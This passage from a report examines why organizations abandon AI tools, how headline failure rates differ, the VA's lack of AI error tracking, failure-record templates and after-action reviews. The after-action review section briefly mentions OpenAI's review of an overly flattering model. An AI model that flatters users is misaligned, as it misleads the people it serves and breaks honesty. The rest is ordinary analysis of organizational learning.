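Where a cell gives two numbers, the first is from the paper's text and the second is from its summary table. The lower number for development challenges may well be a subtotal, since the text reports 26 such cases, 23 of which involved poor model performance. The biggest discrepancy is in organizational dynamics, but even 10 cases out of 91 is a far smaller share than 9 out of 17.

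Ethical concerns appear in 89% of the public cases but only three of the 17 survey cases, while resource constraints appear in 4% of the public cases and more than half of the survey cases. Among the 12 survey projects that did stop, ethical concerns appear in three and resource constraints in six, so the contrast doesn't depend on the five that never stopped. Seventeen volunteered projects are far too few to show how common each reason is across the economy, but the difference from the public cases is so large that a few different answers would not reverse it.

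Most of the difference probably comes from what outsiders can see. A person whom an algorithm has treated unfairly can go to a journalist, and AIAAIC, like the other public databases, depends on such publicity. Few outsiders see a project's budget. The methods also differ. Chappidi and Singh inferred the reasons in the public cases from published accounts, whereas survey respondents ticked reasons on a list. Some respondents may have overlooked or played down ethical problems in their own work. The 91 cases out of 2,109 do not establish an abandonment rate of 4%, because AIAAIC leaves out projects that never became controversial, and its editors may not hear about a closure that comes long after the controversy.

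The survey case most like the housing agency's was a chatbot to help people apply for public assistance, which its organization dropped after deployment. The respondent cited worries about misinformation and about people relying on the chatbot too much, and said that priorities had changed, few people had used it in the pilot, the timeline was too long, and nobody had defined success. A newspaper might well have reported only the worry about misinformation.

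Four of the 12 abandoned projects ended partly because they lacked a definition of success. Most respondents also described no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead with a system. One reason for abandoning a project can lead to another. Chappidi and Singh attribute the end of an Italian algorithm for transferring teachers between schools to a lack of technical expertise, which had made the system impossible to evaluate.

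### Closures that follow a campaign

An earlier study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), defines abandonment more narrowly, as a decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. The researchers reconstructed 40 campaigns against algorithms from news articles, court documents and other public sources. By the time they wrote, 24 of the algorithms had been abandoned and the rest were still in use.

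The campaigns tended to go through six phases, sometimes more than once: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People found out about the algorithm, gathered evidence of what it did, publicized the evidence and argued with the owner, who might then decide to stop and switch the system off. In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received under Medicaid, the public health insurance program. One of them asked the state in a letter to return to human assessments. State officials resisted, and use of the algorithm ended three years later, after a state court had invalidated it.

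A campaign like this leaves plenty of documents, and Johnson and colleagues chose their cases partly because enough public information existed to build a timeline. They suspect that some organizations also had unstated reasons, such as shareholder pressure or poor financial projections. When a tool merely disappoints, there is usually no campaign. Nobody outside the housing agency learns how little time the assistant saves, so nobody gathers or publishes evidence. Unless the agency records its reasons for abandoning the assistant, only a few employees will remember them.

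### What the headline failure rates count

Surveys of companies can estimate how often AI projects end, but the estimates depend on what respondents know. In S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The 1,006 respondents were mid-level and senior IT and business professionals in North America and Europe (Johnston, 2025, *Generative AI experiences rapid adoption, but with mixed outcomes*). On average, they estimated, to the best of their knowledge, that 46% of their organization's AI projects in proof of concept (a small trial to see whether an idea works) ended before production.

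The 42% is therefore a share of companies, not of projects. It includes a company that scrapped six of its ten trials but not one that scrapped 40 out of 100. It also excludes tools that failed after launch, such as the housing agency's assistant. *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (Lazzaro, 2025) presented the figure in June 2025 as the rate "so far this year", but S&P Global collected the answers in October and November 2024.

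S&P Global plausibly links the increase to pressure to deliver generative AI projects quickly, but generative AI also made trials cheaper to start, and a company that tries more ideas will normally discard more of them. Most respondents still saw some benefit. For instance, 74% reported a positive effect on managing costs, down from 79% a year earlier.

The 95% figure comes from Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project. They interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives. They found that 60% of organizations had investigated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% is all the remaining organizations, including the 40% that never investigated such a tool and another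 40% that investigated one but never ran a pilot. Of the organizations that ran a pilot, a quarter successfully implemented a tool.

For general-purpose chatbots, the corresponding figures were 80%, 50% and 40%, so about four in five organizations that piloted one implemented it. The report also defines success inconsistently. Next to these figures, it defines a successful task-specific tool as one that users or executives credited with a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. Its appendix requires only deployment beyond the pilot with measurable indicators, and its summary describes the 95% as organizations "getting zero return". Fortune (2025) used another criterion, "rapid revenue acceleration", and gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees. Challapally and colleagues call their figures "directionally accurate" and warn that six months may be too short to judge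 a complex system.

Surveys published in 2026 use other measures. In a survey by the research firm Gartner with 1,303 responses, 22% of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach (Kitson, 2026, *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*). Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed more than 3,200 business and IT leaders directly involved in their companies' AI work, and 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production. According to *AI Rollback* (2026), a news agency's account of research by the company CambrianEdge.ai, 18% of organizations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives.

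The housing agency example shows how little these numbers have in common. Suppose the agency has piloted five AI tools. It dropped two during testing and is still testing a third. The other two, including the summary assistant, are in use in one department, and the manager still believes the assistant saves 100 hours a month.

| Source | What the figure counts | Would the agency be included? |
|---|---|---|
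| S&P Global, 42% | Companies that abandon most AI projects before production | No, it dropped two of five |
| Challapally and colleagues, 95% | Organizations without a successful task-specific tool | No, because the manager credits the assistant with a large saving |
| *AI Rollback*, 18% | Organizations that abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives | Yes, it dropped two |
| Deloitte, 25% | Respondents with at least 40% of pilots in production | Yes, with exactly 40% |
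| Kitson, 22% | Organizations with AI across several units or an AI-first approach | No, it uses AI in one department |

The agency counts as successful in the S&P Global, MIT and Deloitte figures and as unsuccessful in the other two. It counts as successful in the MIT figure only because its manager is wrong about the time saved, and an interviewer who spoke to a caseworker might have reached the opposite result. These percentages should not be read as a trend, because they measure different things and come from different groups of respondents.

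The surveys do agree that many pilots never become everyday tools, though a pilot that stays small may still be running. In *Agentic AI Use Cases*, a podcast on the next edition of the S&P Global survey, Hanselman and Johnston (2026) describe many projects as stuck in limited deployment, although respondents see most projects as delivering value. Some of the stuck projects will eventually lapse without anyone deciding to end them.

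### Prototypes dropped by the UK's welfare department

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which administers state benefits, had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes by early 2025, according to The Independent. In November 2024, the department had cited two of them as examples of how AI could support its staff. Aigent summarized evidence for decision letters about a disability benefit, to speed up payments. A-cubed helped jobcentre staff steer people toward work.

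The department said that it didn't expect every pilot to progress, and *Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight*, from the British innovation foundation Nesta, likewise says that not every trial will lead somewhere. This is a fair defense, because people build prototypes partly to find out which ideas to drop. But the next team needs to know why an idea failed. Tech Monitor reported that internal communications described "frustrations and false starts" in making AI systems scalable and testing them thoroughly. A housing agency planning its own summary tool would want more detail, such as how often Aigent left out evidence, how many cases the department had checked, and whether accuracy, cost or something else ended the project.

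Tech Monitor reported that the public register of government algorithms listed none of the department's ongoing AI projects, so the register would not have helped much.

Sometimes an organization stops using an AI system for one purpose but keeps the system. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend benefit payments automatically when an AI fraud detector flagged an account as suspicious. Big Issue's *DWP should never use AI to suspend benefit claims, experts insist* reported that the department quietly dropped that policy but kept the detector. A list that marks each system only as active or closed would not show this change, even though automatic suspension was probably the part that mattered most to claimants.

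The department has also kept a disappointing tool, an algorithm it began using in 2021 to detect false claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the tool had produced only a minimal financial return after nearly five years, and the department admitted that it needed retraining. Retraining may be the right choice, but the prototypes at least stopped using up money and staff time. A reader who counts only closures as failures would wrongly conclude that the prototypes did worse than this tool.

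### What a closing record should contain

Chappidi and Singh recommend that guidance on responsible AI should encourage organizations to write down, and keep updating, the conditions for returning to an abandoned system. They didn't test whether such records prevent repeated failures. Their cases do suggest what a record would need to capture, and for the housing agency's assistant it could fit on a page:

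- the product, the version of the model behind it, the task, and the instructions that caseworkers gave it;
- what the agency expected and where the expectation came from, such as the vendor's promise to save 12 minutes per summary;
- what the agency measured and on how many cases, for example a net saving of 3 minutes over 500 summaries, and medical notes missing from 9 of 40 drafts that someone checked;
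- all the reasons for stopping, who gave each one, and which of them settled the matter;
- who made the decision and when, or a plain statement that nobody did;
- what continues after the closure, including data that the vendor still holds and any workarounds that staff have kept;
- the conditions for trying again, and the job title of the person who will check them.

It is important to ask several people why the project ended, because the sponsor may remember a budget cut while the caseworkers remember the missing notes. Both accounts can be true, but they lead to different advice. If the missing notes ended the project, a better model could solve the problem within months. If nobody had time to train the caseworkers, a better model may change very little. And if the agency decided that software should not help determine which sick tenant waits longest, higher accuracy may not be a reason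 to reopen the question.

The entry on what continues should cover staff who keep using AI on their own. Challapally and colleagues found that workers at more than 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. A caseworker who liked the assistant may start pasting tenants' files into a personal chatbot account after the license ends. The practice would then continue without the little oversight the agency once had.

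Conditions for retrying an abandoned project are useful only if somebody can check them. Respondents in Chappidi and Singh's survey said their organizations might return to a project with "more time" or "better employee bandwidth", which are hard to verify. Another respondent's condition, a close partnership with frontline organizations, is easier to check. The housing agency could set a more precise condition by keeping the 40 test files and trying again when a newer model's summaries of them include every medical note and caseworkers need no more than 5 minutes to recheck each draft. At 500 summaries a month, that would save at least 58 hours per month.

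A model that omitted notes from 7% of files would still have about a 5% chance of processing 40 randomly chosen files without an omission. A perfect score on the 40-file test would therefore justify another trial but not an immediate return to full use. The condition also needs a date for the next check, since a result for one model version can soon become outdated.

Much of the record is easier to write before the project ends. If the agency writes down the expected saving and the test of success when it signs the contract, it avoids the problem that contributed to four of the 12 abandoned projects in the survey. It can also make the closing record due at an event that will happen anyway, such as the end of the license or the sponsor's last week at work. The deputy director's handover would be the last good opportunity to ask her why she had wanted the pilot and what she had learned from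 it.

For a prototype that one developer tried for two afternoons, three lines on the task, the reason for stopping and the condition for trying again would be enough instead of a full page. Candid records are harder to get for larger projects, because the person who knows the most is often the sponsor, who also has the most reason to describe the ending kindly. The agency could ask a caseworker to write the first draft and let the sponsor add to it.

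## What an organization needs in order to remember a failure

A closing record does not help the housing agency if the next manager doesn't see it before buying a similar assistant. Institutional memory is what an organization can still find and use from past experience after the people involved have moved on. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, the much-cited paper *Organizational Memory* (Walsh and Ungson, 1991) defines it similarly, as information that an organization has kept from its past and can use in present decisions.

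### Noticing, recording, keeping and finding

A failure can inform a later decision only if someone notices it, someone records it, the record outlasts the people involved, and the person making the decision finds it. Levitt and March's review of earlier research, *Organizational Learning* (1988), describes what tends to go wrong after someone notices a failure.

Much experience goes unrecorded only because recording takes time. Organizations also treat some results as irrelevant to the future without ever deciding to. Levitt and March mention companies that forecast the return on an investment and then ignore how the forecast compares with the actual return. The housing agency does the same if nobody compares the 12 minutes the vendor promised with the 3 minutes the assistant saves.

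Lessons then have to survive staff turnover. Newcomers learn them from written rules, colleagues' stories and working beside experienced people, but this works poorly when many newcomers arrive at once. People find a lesson most easily when they have used it recently and often, and when it belongs to their own part of the organization. A purchasing officer who renews software every three years and never meets the caseworkers would struggle to find the lessons they have learned.

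The agency remembers *n* × *r* × *k* × *f* of its faults, where *n* is the share of faults that staff notice, *r* the share of noticed faults that they record, *k* the share of records that survive and *f* the share of surviving records that people find when they need them. Suppose *r* is 10% and the other three are 90%. Then about 7 faults in 100 can inform a later decision. A perfect archive, with *k* at 100%, would raise this only to 8, whereas recording 20% of noticed faults would raise it to almost 15. These numbers are invented, but a recording rate of 10% isn't especially pessimistic, since the nurses Tucker and Edmondson studied went beyond the immediate fix for only 7% of problems. An agency in this position should make recording easier before it pays for a better database.

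### More than an archive or an expert

An agency has institutional memory of a failure if a manager hired next year, who knows nobody there, would come across the lesson before signing a contract. If the deputy director left a 60-page evaluation of her pilot on a shared drive, the agency has an archive, but the new manager may never find it. A senior caseworker may know that the assistant misses scanned letters, but her knowledge helps only the people who sit near her, and only until she retires.

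Walsh and Ungson distinguish several places where an organization holds its memory. The examples apply them to the housing agency.

| Where memory is held | Example at the agency | How the agency could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | A caseworker knows that the assistant misses scanned letters | She retires |
| Culture | Caseworkers distrust any summary without a medical section | Many recruits arrive at once |
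| Procedures | The approval form tells caseworkers to open every medical attachment | Somebody shortens the form |
| Structure | One coordinator handles all complaints about AI tools | A reorganization abolishes the post |
| Workplace layout | The repairs manager sits near the caseworkers and asks about odd summaries | Staff start working from home |
| Archives outside the organization | The vendor holds the agency's support requests | The contract ends |

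Procedures are often the best place for a lesson that people need every day. As MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* points out, a company that builds a lesson into its work processes gives employees less information to absorb and applies the lesson more consistently. If the approval form includes a step for opening the attachment, a tired caseworker who follows the form will open it without having read about past failures.

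But Levitt and March observe that a procedure preserves the lesson without its history. In five years, a manager may find a form that requires caseworkers to open every attachment and not know why. She might delete the rule while the assistant still misses letters, or keep it long after the vendor has fixed the problem. The form therefore needs a link to a record of the failure that prompted the rule.

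### How Veterans Affairs lost track of AI errors

An organization can run a large safety-reporting system and still have no memory of one type of failure. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to military veterans through the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). In October 2025, the department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), began to review how clinical staff used AI chat tools. It issued a warning in January 2026, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the tools' risks. It published its full findings that June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026).

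Staff could use two general-purpose tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department had built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters clinical information and a prompt, and can copy the answer into the patient's record. The department couldn't measure how widely clinicians did this. A discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, which indicates interest in the tool but doesn't measure its clinical use.

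The inspectors learned more from an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. They classified 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical. Of these, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing information and 6 for other purposes. The department offered tips on writing prompts but didn't vet the prompts or evaluate their output.

To show what could go wrong, the inspectors cited a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written clinical documentation. The AI's rate of hallucination (false or invented content presented as fact) was 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were serious, meaning they might have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of those omissions were serious. The study didn't test VA's tools or prompts, whose error rates are unknown.

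VA hospitals report errors and close calls to a system they share with the military's health agency. The system receives about 180,000 reports a year. VA OIG searched the system for any mention of AI and found none. If AI had featured in one report in 10,000, a year's reports would have contained about 18 mentions. The search probably found none because the system gave staff no obvious way to record AI's part in an error. Its list of causes had no entry for AI, and a patient safety manager could classify an event by what happened to the patient without mentioning the AI tool. The department's National Center for Patient Safety had asked for an AI entry in 2025 but had received no formal decision.

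AI-written notes also carried no label, so if a clinician discovered that a popular prompt dropped drug allergies, nobody could search for the other notes it had produced. The department therefore had trouble at every step, from noticing a pattern to finding the affected records.

VA applied much stricter rules to a similar tool it was piloting, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as "high-impact", a federal category that requires safeguards including testing before deployment, continued monitoring, staff training and human oversight. VA didn't put the chat tools in this category, although most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chat tool writes new text that can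 go into a medical record.

The leaders had a better argument in federal policy, which told agencies to remove needless bureaucracy. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". No agency can test every use of a general-purpose tool, but notes and summaries accounted for 73 of the 79 clinical prompts, so testing those two tasks would have covered most of what staff were sharing. The inspectors took a similar approach when they used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and documents. They used standardized, peer-reviewed prompts and then checked the output against the sources.

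After the January warning, VA's AI leaders gave the patient safety center a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI. The center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system, teach staff to recognize and report AI-related events, and check whether AI contributed to the errors it investigates. In June, VA OIG recommended that the health service define which clinical uses it permits and who oversees them, consider extending the scribe's safeguards to the chat tools, and cover AI risks in its existing safety programs. The health service agreed in principle with the first recommendation, agreed with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three. The patient safety center has also supplied information for the support materials of AI tools that VA has not yet released.

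A new reporting category should help staff record errors involving AI, but they will still have to notice that AI contributed. The plan also promises "transparency mechanisms" but does not specifically commit VA to labeling AI-written notes. Unless VA labels them, staff still won't be able to find the other notes that a faulty prompt produced.

### Remembering the wrong lesson

An organization can also remember the wrong lesson. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misjudged which action caused which result.

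For example, the housing agency might add "include all medical notes" to the assistant's instructions in the same week that the vendor switches to a newer model. Omissions fall, and the agency concludes that the new instruction worked. A year later it copies the instruction into another product, which omits notes anyway. The agency could have avoided the mistake by running some saved files on the newer model without the instruction.

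People also learn false lessons when the result looks the same whatever they do. If caseworkers correct every draft before the repairs manager sees it, every set of instructions seems to work, and the agency will probably stay with the one it tried first.

An organization can also fall into a competency trap, where it becomes so practiced with an inferior method that a better one seems worse. The agency's caseworkers now spend 21 minutes on a summary, 12 with the assistant and 9 on rechecking. If a rival product took them 25 minutes in the first week but 15 after a month, an agency that ran a one-week trial would reject the better product and record that it was slower. Levitt and March consider these traps especially harmful when newer methods are better than older ones, which is often true of AI tools.

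People's positions also affect how they explain a failure. Supporters of a policy tend to say it failed because nobody pursued it vigorously enough, while new leaders tend to judge past results more harshly than their predecessors did. A record should therefore separate what staff measured from what they think caused it, so that the measurement is still useful if a later manager disagrees with the explanation.

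Many organizations have only a few failures to learn from. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations interpret rare events and balance the need to agree on an interpretation with the need to get it right. It warns that the methods it describes don't guarantee valid knowledge. At the housing agency, everyone might quickly agree that the model "can't handle medical language" simply because that explanation blames nobody in the room.

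A single missing note proves that the fault can happen and often shows how, but it doesn't show how frequently. If one of three randomly chosen drafts omits a note, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%. If 9 of 40 do, it narrows to between 11% and 38%. Frequent changes make the rate harder to estimate, because an agency that rewrites the assistant's instructions every week may never collect 40 comparable drafts.

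### Fixing the draft or questioning the assumption

The organizational learning theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished single-loop learning, which corrects an action, from double-loop learning, which revises the assumption behind it. A caseworker who restores the doctor's note and a manager who tells everyone to check for medical notes both correct an action without asking why the notes go missing.

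Suppose the agency looks more closely at the nine faulty drafts in its sample of 40. In three, the model received a typed note and left it out of the draft. In the other six, the note was a scanned letter, and the software that sends case files to the model had skipped it. The agency had wrongly assumed that the model received everything in the file.

In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) apply Argyris and Schön's distinction to AI and argue that organizations often record the lesson of an incident as another prohibition. In their example, a rule tells an AI system to empathize with upset customers before discussing a solution, but one customer wants a specific refund and gets angrier with each sympathetic reply. If the company concludes that empathy was wrong, it learns only to avoid empathy, whereas concluding that the system misjudged what the customer needed would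 teach it what to check next time.

Li and Zhao pair a case in which a rule worked with one in which it failed, then look for the smallest difference that explains the change. At the housing agency, the assistant includes one tenant's typed letter and omits another's scanned letter. The letters differ in format, so caseworkers should ask whether a file contains scans. Li and Zhao propose the method for others to test and acknowledge that a pair of cases may have several plausible explanations. For instance, scanned letters may also be older or longer than typed ones, so the agency would have to retype the scanned letter and try again.

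The agency could also ask a more basic question, whether the repairs manager should rank sick tenants from summaries at all. Asking this every time a note goes missing would be excessive, but it becomes reasonable when caseworkers keep making the same correction.

### Do models change too fast for records to matter?

A skeptical manager could object to keeping any of these records:

1. AI models are improving very quickly.
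2. A failure record describes a model version that the provider will soon replace.
3. The new version will probably not have the same fault.
4. By the time anyone reads the record, it will therefore be useless or misleading, and the time spent writing it will have been wasted.

There is strong evidence that AI agents are rapidly getting better at research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an assessment of public models for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude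 that abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

A higher success rate doesn't mean that a particular fault will disappear. When success rises from 23% to 46%, failure falls from 77% to 54%, which is still about 70% of the original rate. The Rundown AI notes that some of the improvement may also have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate. Progress is uneven as well. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. An average for research tasks is therefore little help in predicting whether the next model will omit a doctor's note from a housing file.

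More importantly, many faults come from the workflow, not the model version. A better model might include the three typed notes that the current one left out, but it can't include the six letters it never receives. If the sample is typical, about 75 of the 500 summaries each month (15%) would still lack a medical note after the upgrade. The upgrade also wouldn't fix any other weaknesses in the agency's process, such as caseworkers having no time to reread files.

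The agency can test which type of fault it has. It can type out a scanned letter and give the text to the same model. If the new draft includes the warning, the fault is in how the letter reaches the model. It can also give a newer model the same file and instructions. If the newer model includes a typed note that the old one omitted, the fault was probably in the old model. The agency should run each file several times, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

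The two types of fault sometimes overlap. A better model might detect that the file lists an attachment it can't open and warn the caseworker. And when the vendor fixes the file transfer, staff may discover that the model misreads doctors' handwriting, which nobody could see while it received no scans.

The manager's objection still holds for some records, since the quirks of a model that will be replaced by spring aren't worth a day of documentation. But if the agency writes nothing down, caseworkers may go on telling recruits that "the assistant can't do medical notes" long after it can. If that outdated rule makes them spend 9 minutes rechecking each summary, it could waste up to 75 hours a month. Rapid change is therefore a good reason to give a lesson an expiry date.

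A lesson about a model should expire when the model's version changes, and a lesson about a workflow should expire when the relevant part of the workflow changes. Both also need a fixed expiry date, in case the vendor changes something without telling the agency. When a lesson expires, staff should retest it before dropping the precaution. They should keep the old record because it contains the test, which they would need if a later update brought the fault back.

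### A failure record for the missing note

A failure record covers one fault rather than a whole project, as a closing record does, and is most useful while the system is still running. The housing agency's record of the missing doctor's note might look like this, with invented version numbers and dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date and task | October 14, 2026; draft a case summary for the repairs manager |
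| Product and model version | Office assistant 8.3, running on model version 5.1 |
| What happened | The draft omitted a doctor's warning that bedroom mold endangers a tenant with lung disease |
| Check that caught it | The caseworker happened to remember the letter; no required check would have caught the omission |
| How often | 9 of 40 randomly chosen drafts lacked a medical note |
| Workflow fault | In 6 drafts, the software didn't send a scanned letter to the model |
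| Model fault | In 3 drafts, the model received a typed note and omitted it |
| Assumption to revise | The model sees everything in the case file |
| Precaution for now | Caseworkers open all medical documents before they approve a summary |
| Evidence | Links to the 40 files, the original drafts and the approved versions, with restricted access |
| Retest | January 15, 2027, or earlier if the model version or the file transfer changes |
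| Person responsible | AI tools coordinator |
| Where the lesson appears | Approval form and license renewal checklist |

The entry on the check is easy to leave out, but the agency needs it to judge how well it is protected against similar errors. Writing only "A caseworker caught the error" leaves out that the caseworker happened to remember one letter. The agency can't rely on that happening again, whereas it could expect the approval form to catch the next error if the form had caught this one.

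The software should attach the product, model version and date to every draft. This label, which VA's notes lacked, would let the agency find every summary written with help from a faulty version. The coordinator can investigate the cause and add the sample later. A caseworker would then only have to describe what was missing and how it was discovered, which should take a minute or two.

The record should link to the tenant's medical letter instead of copying it, so that only staff with permission can read the letter. The record also shouldn't name the caseworker who nearly approved the faulty draft. Li and Zhao warn that lasting records that identify individuals can discourage the candor those records depend on. A job title is usually enough for later readers, although in a small office it may still identify someone.

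The last entry in the table is about finding the records when they are needed. The coordinator could keep perfect failure records that the purchasing officer never opens. A question on the renewal checklist, with a link to the product's open records, brings them up when the agency is deciding whether to pay for another year.

Suppose the coordinator repeats the test on January 15 with model version 5.4. All the typed notes appear, but the same six scanned letters are missing. She can mark the model fault as absent in this version and leave the workflow fault open. Caseworkers could stop rereading typed notes in full, but they should spot-check some because 40 files are too few to rule out occasional omissions. They would still open every scan. If this cut the average recheck from 9 minutes to 4, the agency's net saving would rise from 25 hours a month to about 67.

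## After-action reviews

A failure record describes a fault that somebody has already noticed. At the housing agency, each caseworker sees only a small share of the drafts and may not think a single omission is worth recording. An after-action review is a structured discussion held soon after a piece of work. It covers what was intended, what happened, why, and what to change. A review would let the caseworkers and the repairs manager compare what each has seen.

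### The Army's five questions

After-action reviews come from the US Army. Garvin (2000), in *The U.S. Army's After Action Reviews*, describes the Army as one of the few organizations that have made this kind of reflection routine, especially for groups. The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) defines the review as a professional discussion of a training event in which soldiers "discover for themselves what happened" and work out how to improve. A facilitator outlines the plan, then leads a discussion of how the event actually went.

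In early reviews at the Army's National Training Center, a highly qualified officer analyzed what the leader and soldiers had done wrong, then left them a checklist for the next mission, according to The Systems Thinker's *Emergent Learning in Action*. The sessions often became adversarial, and the critiques did not produce the results the Army wanted.

The U.S. Army's *After Action Reviews and Reports* lists five questions, which come to this:

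1. What was supposed to happen?
2. What happened?
3. Why?
4. How can the group repeat what went well?
5. How can it correct what went badly?

The order helps because people often disagree about the plan without knowing it. The housing agency's manager might say the assistant was supposed to save 12 minutes per summary, while the repairs manager assumed it would include every medical note. If they start by arguing about why the tool failed, they will be explaining two different failures. An informal review can take a few minutes, and a major formal one several hours.

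### Audits, inquiries, investigations and postmortems

Several other processes also look back at past work. The table shows what each might ask about the missing medical notes.

| Process | Question at the housing agency | Who usually runs it |
|---|---|---|
| After-action review | What should we do differently next month? | The people who did the work |
| Audit | Do the summaries meet the agency's standard? | Someone independent of the team |
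| Disciplinary inquiry | Did a caseworker break a rule by approving a draft unread? | A manager or personnel officer |
| Root-cause investigation | Why does the software skip scanned letters? | Technical specialists |
| Blameless postmortem | How did the file transfer fail, and what would prevent another failure? | The engineers responsible for the system |

An audit can show that 9 of 40 drafts lack a medical note, but the caseworkers may learn nothing from it. A root-cause investigation may take weeks and require access to the vendor's code. An after-action review can use the results of both, but its participants only need to understand the problem well enough to improve the next month's work.

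After-action reviews closely resemble the blameless postmortems used in software engineering. After an outage, engineers write down a timeline, the damage, the causes and a list of repairs, and assign someone to each repair. "Blameless" means they assume their colleagues acted sensibly on what they knew at the time, and ask why the system allowed an ordinary mistake to do so much harm. A postmortem normally starts from an incident, whereas an after-action review can follow an ordinary week and gives equal attention to what went well. The two can overlap. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's review of an overly flattering model to a good outage postmortem, though the service had not gone down.

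Keeping reviews separate from discipline is hard in practice. Suppose a review reveals that a clerk has been opening and closing files without reading them. The group should discuss why the check takes so long that people fake it. A manager who also wants to examine the clerk's conduct should do so in a separate process with its own evidence. Otherwise, caseworkers will say much less at the next review. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the US health agency AHRQ, likewise tells teams not to blame any individual for what went badly.

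### What the meta-analyses found

The best-known evidence is *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, in which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples from 31 studies, covering 2,136 individuals or teams. They counted a session as a debrief, their word for an after-action review, only if participants actively worked things out, the purpose was improvement rather than judgment, the discussion concerned specific events, and the information came from more than one source. This excluded performance appraisals, private diaries and coaching sessions in which someone only told people how to improve.

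On average, people and teams that held reviews outperformed comparison groups by 0.67 standard deviations. Three samples had far larger effects than the rest, and without them the average was 0.54. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli express these results as improvements of 25% and 21%, and later writers often repeat the 25% figure.

The percentage is easy to misread because it matches a gain in rank, not output. With an effect of 0.67, the average person who had a review would outperform about 75% of people who had none, instead of 50%, a difference of 25 percentage points. Suppose caseworkers catch 70% of omissions on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between caseworkers. An effect of 0.67 would raise their average to about 77%, which is worthwhile but only about a tenth more omissions caught.

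Forty of the 46 samples came from simulated tasks and six from real work. The average effect was 0.70 in simulations and 0.56 in real settings, and the difference disappeared when the three outliers were removed. Reviews therefore don't seem less effective in real work, although six samples are too few to be sure. How the studies measured performance made a bigger difference. The effect was 1.07 for subjective ratings and 0.58 for objective measures, so the agency should count missing notes before and after its reviews instead of asking caseworkers whether the reviews helped.

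Many of the studies did not assign people to reviews at random, and only two were unpublished. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no clear sign that journals had favored positive results, but they could not rule it out.

Keiser and Arthur later conducted another meta-analysis, which QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021) summarizes for child welfare agencies. They also found that reviews improved task performance, along with knowledge, attitudes and processes such as communication. The two analyses differ on how to run a review:

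| Feature | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | Effect of 0.75 with one and 0.25 without, but only two samples had none | Team reviews work better when the team leads itself; individual reviews work better with an expert |
| Structure | More structure may help, but nearly all the reviews had some | Makes no difference |
| Records of the event | Video and other electronic aids made little difference | Objective records, such as video or documents, make reviews particularly effective |
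| Length | No clear relationship with the effect; average 18 minutes | Reviews over 20 minutes help individuals more than teams |

Two samples are weak evidence for hiring a facilitator, so an agency could reasonably let a caseworker lead the review. The findings on records may disagree partly because Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only electronic aids, whereas Keiser and Arthur's records could be documents. Records should matter more than usual for work with AI, because a caseworker who has corrected 30 drafts is unlikely to remember what the assistant originally wrote in any of them.

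Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found the largest effect, 1.20, when reviews were meant to improve a team and the studies measured the team's performance. Two of the three outliers were in that group, and without them the effect fell to 0.55. Matching what a review discusses to what is measured is still sensible, but these results don't justify expecting it to double the benefit.

It is uncertain how far these results transfer to office work with AI. QIC-WD notes that most of the rigorous studies took place in training, where an instructor usually knows the right answer and can plant a problem for people to find. Participants also get to try again soon, and the studies in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's analysis averaged more than three review sessions. A caseworker, by contrast, may never learn that an approved summary left out a letter from the case file. The agency will probably benefit less unless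 it recreates these training conditions by checking some drafts against their files and repeating the review on similar work.

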